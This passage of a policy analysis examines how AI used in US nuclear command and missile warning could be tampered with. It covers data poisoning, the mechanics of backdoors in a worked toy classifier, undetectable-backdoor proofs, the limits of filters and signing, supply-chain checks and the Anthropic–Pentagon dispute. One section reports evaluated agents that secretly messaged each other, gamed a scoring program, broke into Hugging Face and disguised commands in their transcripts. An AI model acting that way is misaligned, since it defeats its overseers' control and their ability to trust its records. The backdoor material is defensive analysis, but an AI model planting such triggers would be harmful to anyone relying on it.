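Checks on a weights file begin after training, too late to catch someone who interfered with the data. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) listed data poisoning among the weaknesses that made machine learning too immature for nuclear operations without human control. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that poisoned data could plant backdoors in NC3. Neither tests the idea. The experiments that do used language models, photographs, laser scans and sound recordings, so applying their results to missile warning takes some inference.

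### Who can alter the data

The Pentagon has not published the data pipeline of a missile-warning model. The table below applies ordinary machine learning practice to the task.

| Stage | What happens | Who could alter the data |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors record launches, aircraft and background heat, and engineers may add commercial or open data | Sensor operators, data suppliers, and foreign states whose launches the sensors record |
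| Labelling | Analysts or contractors mark each event as a missile, a space launch or something else | The labellers, and anyone who can edit the label file |
| Cleaning | Programs remove duplicates and faulty readings and convert formats | Whoever writes or runs those programs |
| Simulation | Software generates attacks that nobody has observed | The simulator's programmers, and the analysts who supply its figures on foreign missiles |
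| Storage | The archive waits on a server, sometimes for years | Administrators and network intruders |
| Training | Engineers divide the data into training and test sets, choose random starting weights and run the training program | The engineers, or an outside company that does the work |

A foreign state can influence the training data without access to American computers. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, points out that an enemy could attach patterns to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to photograph. A state that tests missiles knows that foreign satellites record the flights, and could in principle give some of its test missiles an unusual feature for a model to learn. Every label would be correct. But test flights are rare, so this could work only if engineers gave each one a lot of weight in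 training, for example by generating many variations of every real launch.

A military model may also depend on public data even when the military's own archive is secret. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers are adopting open datasets and pretrained models because some systems are very slow or impossible to build without them. When developers start with a pretrained model, the secret data only adjusts a model that has already learned from public data.

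### Training for an attack that nobody has recorded

A warning model has no real attacks to train on, so it depends heavily on simulated ones, which makes the simulator an attractive target. An attacker who changes one simulator setting, such as how long a missile's engines burn, corrupts every example that depends on it, whereas relabeling a recording corrupts only that example. If engineers use the same simulator to produce the test set, the test set will contain the same error, and the model will pass by reproducing it.

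Engineers could expose many false settings by comparing simulated test launches with recorded ones. They could also have a separate team build a second simulator for the tests. Neither method can confirm what a large attack would look like, and both teams might rely on the same mistaken intelligence about a foreign missile.

The rarity of attacks also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. Suppose an archive holds a million detections, of which 500 are simulated attack tracks. A model that misses all 500 and gets everything else right is 99.95% accurate. In general, if a class makes up a fraction β of the test data, failing on the whole class lowers overall accuracy by at most β.

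Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, demonstrated data poisoning with about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars and trained a small neural network on the altered data. The network then classified 96% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

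The attack was easier to detect than the accuracy figure suggests. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the truck recordings in the training data, and anyone who looked at the results for trucks alone would have noticed the failure. A missile-warning programme would surely report its results on missile attacks separately. To get past that test, an attacker would need the model to recognise missile attacks normally and fail only on a chosen signal.

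### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The track classifier from the earlier sections can show how this works. Suppose it has a third input, t, which is 1 if a track contains some odd feature that never occurs naturally and 0 otherwise:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + w₃ × t + b))

During training, each track changes the weight w₃ by an amount proportional to (p − y) × t, where y is 1 for a missile and 0 for anything else. An ordinary track has t = 0, so it doesn't change w₃. If an attacker adds missile tracks that contain the odd feature and are labeled "not a missile", each one lowers w₃. These tracks also change the other weights, but the ordinary tracks push those back.

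Suppose w₃ ends up at −10 and the other weights keep their original values. A missile climbing through 100 km at 2,500 m/s still scores 0.999. If the same missile shows the odd feature, it scores 0.05, and the program does not report it. Every track in an ordinary test set lacks the feature (t = 0), so the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers as the clean one on that set, including on the attacks in it.

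The formula also shows why adding clean data is a weak remedy. A million more ordinary tracks would contribute nothing to w₃. The toy model captures the main difficulty, although real neural networks do not confine a trigger to one weight, and training on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor.

In practice, attackers have to get the network to learn the feature. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) traces the research back to BadNets, an attack that stamped a small visible patch on some training images and relabelled them. Accuracy on unmodified images barely changed. An attacker can also tamper with the training program or, as a supplier could, edit the weights directly. *SoK* (2025) covers all three methods.

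If a backdoor hid missiles from a model that analyzes satellite data, ground radars would still detect them later in their flight, as long as the radar data did not pass through the same model. Because this detection would come later, the President would lose some minutes of warning.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that attacks would get harder as datasets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by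 a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

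In this experiment, Souly and colleagues tested only a simple behaviour, writing gibberish. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that makes a model safe and useful. In a separate test, when they kept training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Poisoning public training data is cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined image datasets that developers distribute as lists of web addresses. Some addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to replace the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets they examined, and six adopted the integrity checks they proposed.

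Results on sensor and image models are more mixed. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) attacked a detector that finds road users in laser scans. They added a trigger, a clump of extra points, to a car in 16 of 3,260 training scans and left all the labels correct, so a reviewer checking the labels would have found no errors. When they put the same clump on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported 73% of them as cars. However, a random clump achieved 42%, the detector's score on clean scans fell by six points, and the result comes from a single training run with points inserted by computer. Against another detector, they poisoned 10% of the scans, and their designed trigger did worse than the random one on the main measure.

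The attack worked less well in the most relevant military test. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, and added a patch to some of them as a trigger. When they poisoned 20% of the training images, the trigger worked at most 10% of the time. At 40%, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector's score on clean images fell from 94 to 72, a drop any developer would notice.

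Work on larger image datasets suggests that the figure of 250 poisoned documents for language models does not carry over directly to image models. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), attacks that poisoned 1% of the training data succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time on some models, and attacks that poisoned less generally failed. Each dataset has at least 50,000 training images, so 1% is at least 500 images, twice the number of documents that was enough for a language model with 13 billion weights. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that, in a model that handles both images and text, triggers that worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

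The web attack matters for a system trained on a closed military archive only if its developers start from a public model or add public data. The language model result would apply most directly to a planning or intelligence assistant built on a commercial model. The sensor experiments are a better guide for a missile-warning classifier, and they suggest that an attacker would need to corrupt a larger share of the archive. A contractor who labels the data or a programmer who works on the simulator could do that much more easily than an outsider.

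### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Even if attackers need a lot of poisoned data to plant a backdoor, inspectors can't always find it by studying the finished model, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The attacker in their proof is the person who trains the model. An honest trainer returns a classifier h, whose output is either +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that reverses the answer:

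h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no program running in a reasonable time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing.

The simpler construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the network, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker flips the classifier's answer. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature, so testers could run the model for centuries without finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, an assumption that most modern cryptography also needs. However, an inspector who studied the weights might recognise the signature checker.

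The stronger construction survives even that inspection, but it works only for certain simple networks. One of them classifies an input by the sign of a sum of cosines:

Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each term, and therefore of the sum. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector trying to tell the two distributions apart would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer, including a quantum one.

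Certifying a network by repeating its training can miss a backdoor. A dishonest trainer can use the right data and the right program, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. If checkers repeated the training with the supplier's random numbers, they would reproduce the backdoor and find a perfect match, so they would have to supply the random numbers themselves.

The theorem shows what is possible, not that any real attacker has done it. The stronger proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most practical networks go through. The theorem also does not cover attackers who can only poison data, and the researchers think poisoning would probably leave traces that statistical methods could find.

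Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on data poisoners. An attacker who teaches a model a trigger rule purely through the labels on poisoned examples can only teach a rule that a defender could also learn from the same number of labelled examples. This is because the training program must learn the rule from the poisoned examples, and the defender could run the same program. Tests on four language models agreed with the proof.

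This proof is of limited use for missile warning because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, and may have none before an attack. The proof also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Provenance records and hashes

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists owners of National Security Systems, which include military command and control, among the NSA guide's intended readers.

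The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of where the data came from and every later change to it. Organisations should hash and sign the data when it arrives, protect it from insiders as well as intruders, and verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. They should also ask outside suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison.

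A hash of training data, like a hash of model weights, proves only that nothing has changed since the hash was calculated. Suppose an analyst mislabels a missile test as a space launch on Monday, and a computer hashes the archive on Tuesday. If an intruder alters a record on Wednesday, the hash will no longer match and the training run will stop. But Monday's false label will pass every check, because it was already in the archive when the computer hashed it.

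Engineers can shorten the unprotected period by hashing earlier and more often. Dahme proposes signing the output of every stage and repeatedly combining the hashes of individual records in pairs until a single hash covers the whole dataset. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, checking one record out of a million takes about 20 hashes. The check would have caught a change to the 48 truck labels made after the labelling contractor signed them, but not a change the contractor made before signing.

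The record is still useful in that case, because it shows who signed the labels. Once investigators suspect a contractor, they can find everything the contractor signed, remove it and train a new model. Without the record, they might have to discard the entire archive.

### Filters and trigger searches

Filters are meant to detect poisoned examples from the data itself. One well-known method, spectral signatures, flags examples whose representations in a trained network stand out from the rest of their class. According to a comparison in *RPP* (2026), it caught 93% of the poison from BadNets but only 12% from Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct and is the basis of Parsons and Li's attack. Another filter, ASSET, caught 92% of the Narcissus poison but only 53% from a different attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore cannot be sure of choosing the right filter.

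Spectral signatures also raise false alarms, wrongly flagging 5.6% of the clean examples on BadNets. In an archive of a million records with 250 poisoned ones, a filter with the same rates would catch about 233, miss 17 and flag some 56,000 harmless records. Losing that many records of background heat would hardly matter, but a filter designed to find unusual examples may well flag the rare test launches and simulated attacks that are most important for training the model.

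Many newer filters also need some data that the defender already trusts. *SCR* (2026), for instance, assumes a small set of clean, labelled reference samples. A warning programme could collect these for space launches and aircraft, but its samples of an attack would come from the simulator. Liezenga and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their filter on ordinary photographs and using it on military ones. It separated patched pictures from clean ones well, but it is designed to detect visible patches and would miss a false label.

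Another approach is to search the finished model for a trigger by looking for a small change that pushes many different inputs into the same class, since a backdoor may make such a change unusually easy to find. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that, in tests on image models, the reconstructed trigger worked 60% of the time on average when the search used 100 images and 95% when it used 1,000. The images did not have to resemble the model's training data, so a lack of data from real attacks might not prevent a similar search on a warning model. Finding no trigger would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, and the search would fail against the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem.

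### Retraining from trusted data

If engineers suspect a backdoor, they can continue training the model on data they trust. This may weaken the backdoor, as it did in the language model experiment, but nobody can say in advance how much training is enough. A dishonest trainer can also build the model to resist further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but standard training no longer changes it. Retraining from new weights avoids this problem, but only helps if the training data is no longer poisoned.

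The NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. Results published five months later by Souly and colleagues suggest that this advice is weak, at least for language models, because an attacker who needs a fixed number of examples loses little when the defender doubles the training data.

The agency also suggests using several distinct models and taking the majority answer, which looks more promising if each model learns from different data. If engineers divided an archive with 250 poisoned records at random among ten models, each model would get about 25 of them. That is far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the language models, although the threshold for a warning model could be quite different. But each model would also get only a tenth of the test launches, and if the poison came from the simulator, all ten would learn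 the same mistake.

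## Supply-chain checks on models, software and chips

Training ten models on separate data achieves little if all ten load the same tampered software library or run on the same tampered chip. The US military has checked suppliers and parts for decades, and many of its checks would apply to a model, but it designed them mainly for components whose correct behaviour can be specified. The checks can show who made a component and whether anyone has swapped it, but they provide much less evidence about how a model will behave.

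### How the Pentagon checks suppliers and parts

The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies that design, make and package chips under secure conditions, through a scheme that began in 2004. Programmes that build critical systems must use accredited suppliers for custom military chips, but ordinary commercial chips are exempt. One argument for the exemption is that a saboteur at a commercial factory can't easily tell which chips will end up in a weapon.

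Counterfeiting is more common than sabotage. A dealer might sand the markings off a used chip, print new ones and sell it as unused. In 2012, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. Contractors must now buy electronic parts from the original manufacturer or its authorised dealers where they can, and take extra care with parts from anyone else.

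A company that needs access to classified information also has to obtain a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines its foreign owners, directors, lenders and customers. If a foreign owner could influence classified work, the company may have to put that work under American managers who have no ties to the owner.

Contractors must also protect military information on their own computers. The usual standard has 110 requirements, and the Pentagon is phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme to check that contractors meet them. The standard mainly protects confidentiality. It would make a model's training data harder to steal, and some of its access controls would also hinder tampering, but the assessment does not check whether the data is labelled correctly.

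The last of these checks, a software bill of materials, lists the components of a program with their suppliers and versions. In 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in thousands of products. Organisations with good lists could search them for Log4j, while others had to check their systems one by one. A bill of materials only helps people find components they already know are bad.

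### Old parts and few suppliers

These checks are harder to apply to nuclear command systems. *An Examination of the US NC3 Industrial and Innovation Base* (Gardner, 2019) describes an industry with so few producers that the Pentagon often has only one possible supplier. Gardner, a colonel who directed a National Defense University course on the industry, offered this as a working hypothesis for students to test. If it is right, security checks are much less effective, because the Pentagon cannot easily reject a supplier when nobody else makes the part. Companies also told Gardner that they had trouble keeping skilled staff in a field that builds a new system once every 25 years.

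A later study from the same course (National Defense University, 2020) concluded that the government had not given industry enough reason to take part in modernisation. It also listed security clearances and secure facilities among the obstacles. Both protect the supply chain, but stricter requirements for them can leave the Pentagon with even fewer suppliers.

The equipment is also old. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a system for coordinating nuclear forces still used a 1970s IBM computer and eight-inch floppy disks, and that spare parts were hard to find. The Air Force has since replaced the disks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Navy is extending the life of the E-6B, an aircraft that relays orders to the nuclear forces, until fiscal year 2038. Once a manufacturer stops making a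 part, buyers may have to buy from independent dealers, the most likely source of counterfeits.

The floppy disks were scarce, but their design never changed, so checkers had to understand it only once. The libraries and chips that run machine learning models change every year or two, so checkers would have to keep learning new designs. Suppliers would still be scarce, since only a handful of companies can train the largest models.

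### The suppliers behind one model

A hypothetical contractor builds an assistant that summarises plans and readiness reports for STRATCOM's staff. The contractor downloads a publicly available base model, fine-tunes it on military documents using a rented computing service, and delivers the result to an isolated network. These are the usual links in such a supply chain.

| Link | Checks that exist | What they leave out |
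|---|---|---|
| Base model | Bans on certain developers; the developer's signature | Any review of how the developer trained it |
| Fine-tuning data | Clearances for the people who handle it; provenance records | A reliable test for poisoned examples |
| File format | Malware scans; formats that cannot contain programs | The effect of the numbers in the file |
| Software libraries | Bills of materials; lists of known flaws | Sabotage that nobody has discovered |
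| Training service | Government authorisation of cloud services; contractor security rules | Proof that the service ran the training program it received |
| Accelerator chips | Counterfeit rules; bans on certain manufacturers | An accredited factory for the most advanced chips |
| Firmware | The manufacturer's signature, which the chip verifies when it starts | Independent review of the code |

The training service is the hardest link in the supply chain for outsiders to check. The contractor sends it data and a training program and gets back a file of weights. A dishonest technician could add a few hundred examples to the data or use altered random numbers, and the file would look much like any other. The contractor could repeat the training elsewhere and compare the weights, but for a large model this could cost as much as the original training.

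Accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, are made outside the trusted factory system. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, while GlobalFoundries, a long-standing trusted supplier to the Pentagon, stopped developing chips that advanced in 2018. In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to build a secure production line for advanced military chips, but the line will help only if accelerator designers use it. The small collision-avoidance networks described in the aviation section could run on much older processors, which trusted factories can make.

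A buyer can partly check an accelerator by running the same model on another manufacturer's chip and comparing the outputs. The two chips may round some numbers differently, so the buyer has to accept small discrepancies. The buyer would also miss a fault that a saboteur designed to appear only on a particular input.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, and manufacturers usually keep it secret. If an accelerator with secret firmware affected a critical signal, it would probably fail the source-code rule in the Air Force's nuclear software manual. The manual would not apply to STRATCOM's assistant if officers only read its summaries.

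### Malicious files on public repositories

The best-documented attacks on this supply chain exploit the file formats used to share models. Developers have often shared models as "pickle" files, which come from the programming language Python and can contain code that runs when the file is opened. A user may therefore run an attacker's program just by loading a model.

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. One of them connected the user's computer to an outside machine and let whoever controlled that machine run commands on it. A year later, another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that the site's scanner had missed. Their creators had deliberately broken the files partway through. The scanner stopped with an error, but a computer opening the files ran the malicious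 instructions at the beginning before it reached the broken part.

Many developers now use a format called safetensors, which holds only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. It prevents this attack, and a military buyer could refuse pickle files. However, safetensors does not protect against harmful weights. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The edited model did almost as well as the original on a standard test, and it contained no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

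### Model signing and AI bills of materials

If models had been signed, anyone who checked the signer's identity would have detected Mithril's copy. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers all the files.

The developer can also link each signature to an identity, such as a company's build system, and record it in a public log. If a thief signs something in the developer's name, the developer can find the unexpected entry. A classified programme would need a private log, and somebody would have to check it for unexpected entries.

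An AI bill of materials extends the software ingredient list to base models, datasets and training methods. Two widely used formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for this information. If someone discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, the Pentagon could use the lists to find every system derived from it. But the supplier fills in the list, and checking a list of training data against a file of weights is much harder than checking a list of libraries against the files on a disc.

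The main weakness of signing is that a signature covers whatever the signer's computers produce. The track classifier from the earlier sections shows how a correctly signed file can still be harmful:

1. The training server produces weights of 0.004 for speed and 0.05 for altitude, with b = −8. The developers test this file, and it passes.
2. A build server converts the file to the format that the warning computer uses. An attacker who controls the build server changes the speed weight to 0.003.
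3. The build server sends the converted file to the signing system, which signs it with the developer's genuine key.
4. The warning centre verifies the signature and loads the file.

The signature is valid, and nobody has altered the file since the developer signed it. The missile at 100 km and 2,500 m/s still scores 0.99, and the airliner still scores close to zero. But a hypersonic glider at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 2,000 m/s now scores 0.38 instead of 0.82, so the program no longer reports it.

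Attackers have compromised ordinary software through its supply chain. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software, and inserted a backdoor while the system was compiling the program. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments.

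The developers in the example could have caught the change by testing the signed file instead of the earlier one, if their tests included a glider. They could also have repeated the conversion on a separate computer and compared the two files bit for bit. This is practical even for a very large model because conversion is quick and can give identical results every time. To evade this check, an attacker would have to control both computers or interfere before the conversion. The check would miss interference during training, because both computers would convert the same harmful weights and produce matching files.

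### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them worked on tricking the program that scored the tasks, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers.

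The investigators' main findings about tampering concern OpenAI's side, where agents created directories in the cache of an internal package repository and used them to pass messages. The agents also learned to disguise commands in their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small-scale spoofing. On the Hugging Face side, an agent that refused to take part reasoned that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to run code there.

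The main findings do not include any change to another developer's model or dataset on Hugging Face, and the agents' apparent motive gave them little reason to make one. However, Wijk and colleagues were studying the agents' behavior rather than auditing the site's files. They also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. A user who wants to be sure about a particular model can compare it with a copy downloaded before July, or verify a signature that the developer made elsewhere. A hash published by Hugging Face would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who could change a file might also be able to change its hash.

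Organisations often put a package repository between their developers and the internet to control which libraries come in. OpenAI's agents turned theirs into a message board using only their permission to install packages. A classified military network with several AI agents could have the same weakness, even if every library in its repository were genuine.

### What Congress has required

Congress has often dealt with technology supply chains by banning particular suppliers. The 2018 defence authorisation act bars the Pentagon from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE for nuclear command and other nuclear deterrence missions. Section 1532 of the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, similarly requires the Pentagon to remove AI models developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek and by certain other companies connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It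 also restricts contractors from using these models in their work for the Pentagon.

This kind of ban is simple to apply to a product sold under its own name, but harder to apply if an American supplier fine-tunes a banned model and renames it. A bill of materials would reveal the base model if the supplier knew where the weights came from and reported it honestly.

Section 1513 of the same act deals with tampering more directly, by requiring the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys that covers supply-chain risks, data poisoning and theft. The framework must apply to a model's weights and training data as well as its code, and should build on existing contractor rules such as the certification programme. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, and section 1533 sets up a team to assess models. These sections mostly instruct the Pentagon to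 write rules, so contractors have firm duties only once the Pentagon puts those rules in their contracts. The sections also cover the Pentagon's AI in general, without a separate standard for nuclear command. The successor act was still a bill in June 2026, when Senator Kelly added the provision on human responsibility described earlier.

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Section 3252 of the military code covers national security systems, including those used for "command and control of military forces" (Mayer Brown, 2026). It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Section 4713 of the procurement code covers government information technology more widely and refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In March 2026, the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic,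 and the difference in wording became important in court.

### The dispute over Anthropic

According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never given this label to an American company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

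On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give these up, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and formal letters followed in early March. Nuclear agencies acted on the order quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

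The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that could contain backdoors. He also accused the company of seeking an operational veto. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had indicated that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

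In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the section 3252 designation unlawful in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). All the evidence about access showed that once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

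The court held that section 3252 is about covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. It noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding the use of section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon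 unsure that the model would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Supporters of the Pentagon make a similar argument about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, while the legislative record suggests that lawmakers had other threats in mind.

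For now, the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

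The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon was using the tool to contest a supplier's terms of use, not to prevent tampering. The dispute began over a contract, and neither court described sabotage. But the appeals court identified a technical problem that exists regardless of anyone's motives. A model may refuse a task because of its training, and a buyer can't identify every such refusal by inspecting the weights. In a nuclear command system, a refusal at the wrong moment would be a failure of positive control.

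Anthropic's contractual restrictions are different from refusals trained into a model. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy, so breaking the policy would not by itself stop Claude from working. The documented refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. A contract that required a phone call to the supplier would be unworkable during a missile warning, but the Pentagon can reject such a contract through ordinary procurement.

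Banning one company does little about refusals, because every developer of large models trains them to decline some requests. The Pentagon could instead test each model for refusals on the tasks it would perform, and require the supplier to provide weights the military can keep running if the relationship breaks down. It would also need a second supplier ready. Hegseth's order gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, and a nuclear command system that relied on a single model might need most of that time just to certify another.

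## False and manipulated sensor inputs

A model from a trusted supplier, with clean training data and the right weights, can still reach the wrong answer if its inputs are false, whether by accident or because of an opponent. The best public evidence on how a warning system copes with false inputs comes from American false alarms in 1979 and 1980, which involved neither machine learning nor an attacker.

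### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. According to Robert Gates, whose account is reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a military assistant, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that about 250 missiles had been launched. Odom rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

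Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. People usually blame the false warning on a training tape that someone loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive considers this a distortion.

The sensors had worked correctly throughout. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, without going through NORAD, and within 60 seconds their officers had noticed signs that the attack was not real. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them showed none. Brown wrote that dismissing the alarm took less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's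 *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time until NORAD's formal assessment. By Gates's account, the President would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Brown told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the chance of a repeat by forbidding staff to connect the test computer without warning everyone first. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a computer at a new radar site classed a simulated target as real, and an operator in Australia then set a switch to the wrong position during a different test. Officers watching both tests recognised the errors, and no forces reacted. NORAD also got a separate $16 million test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

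A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. On 3 June, the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screen showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The false data returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault.

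Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers could tell the data was false because the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts.

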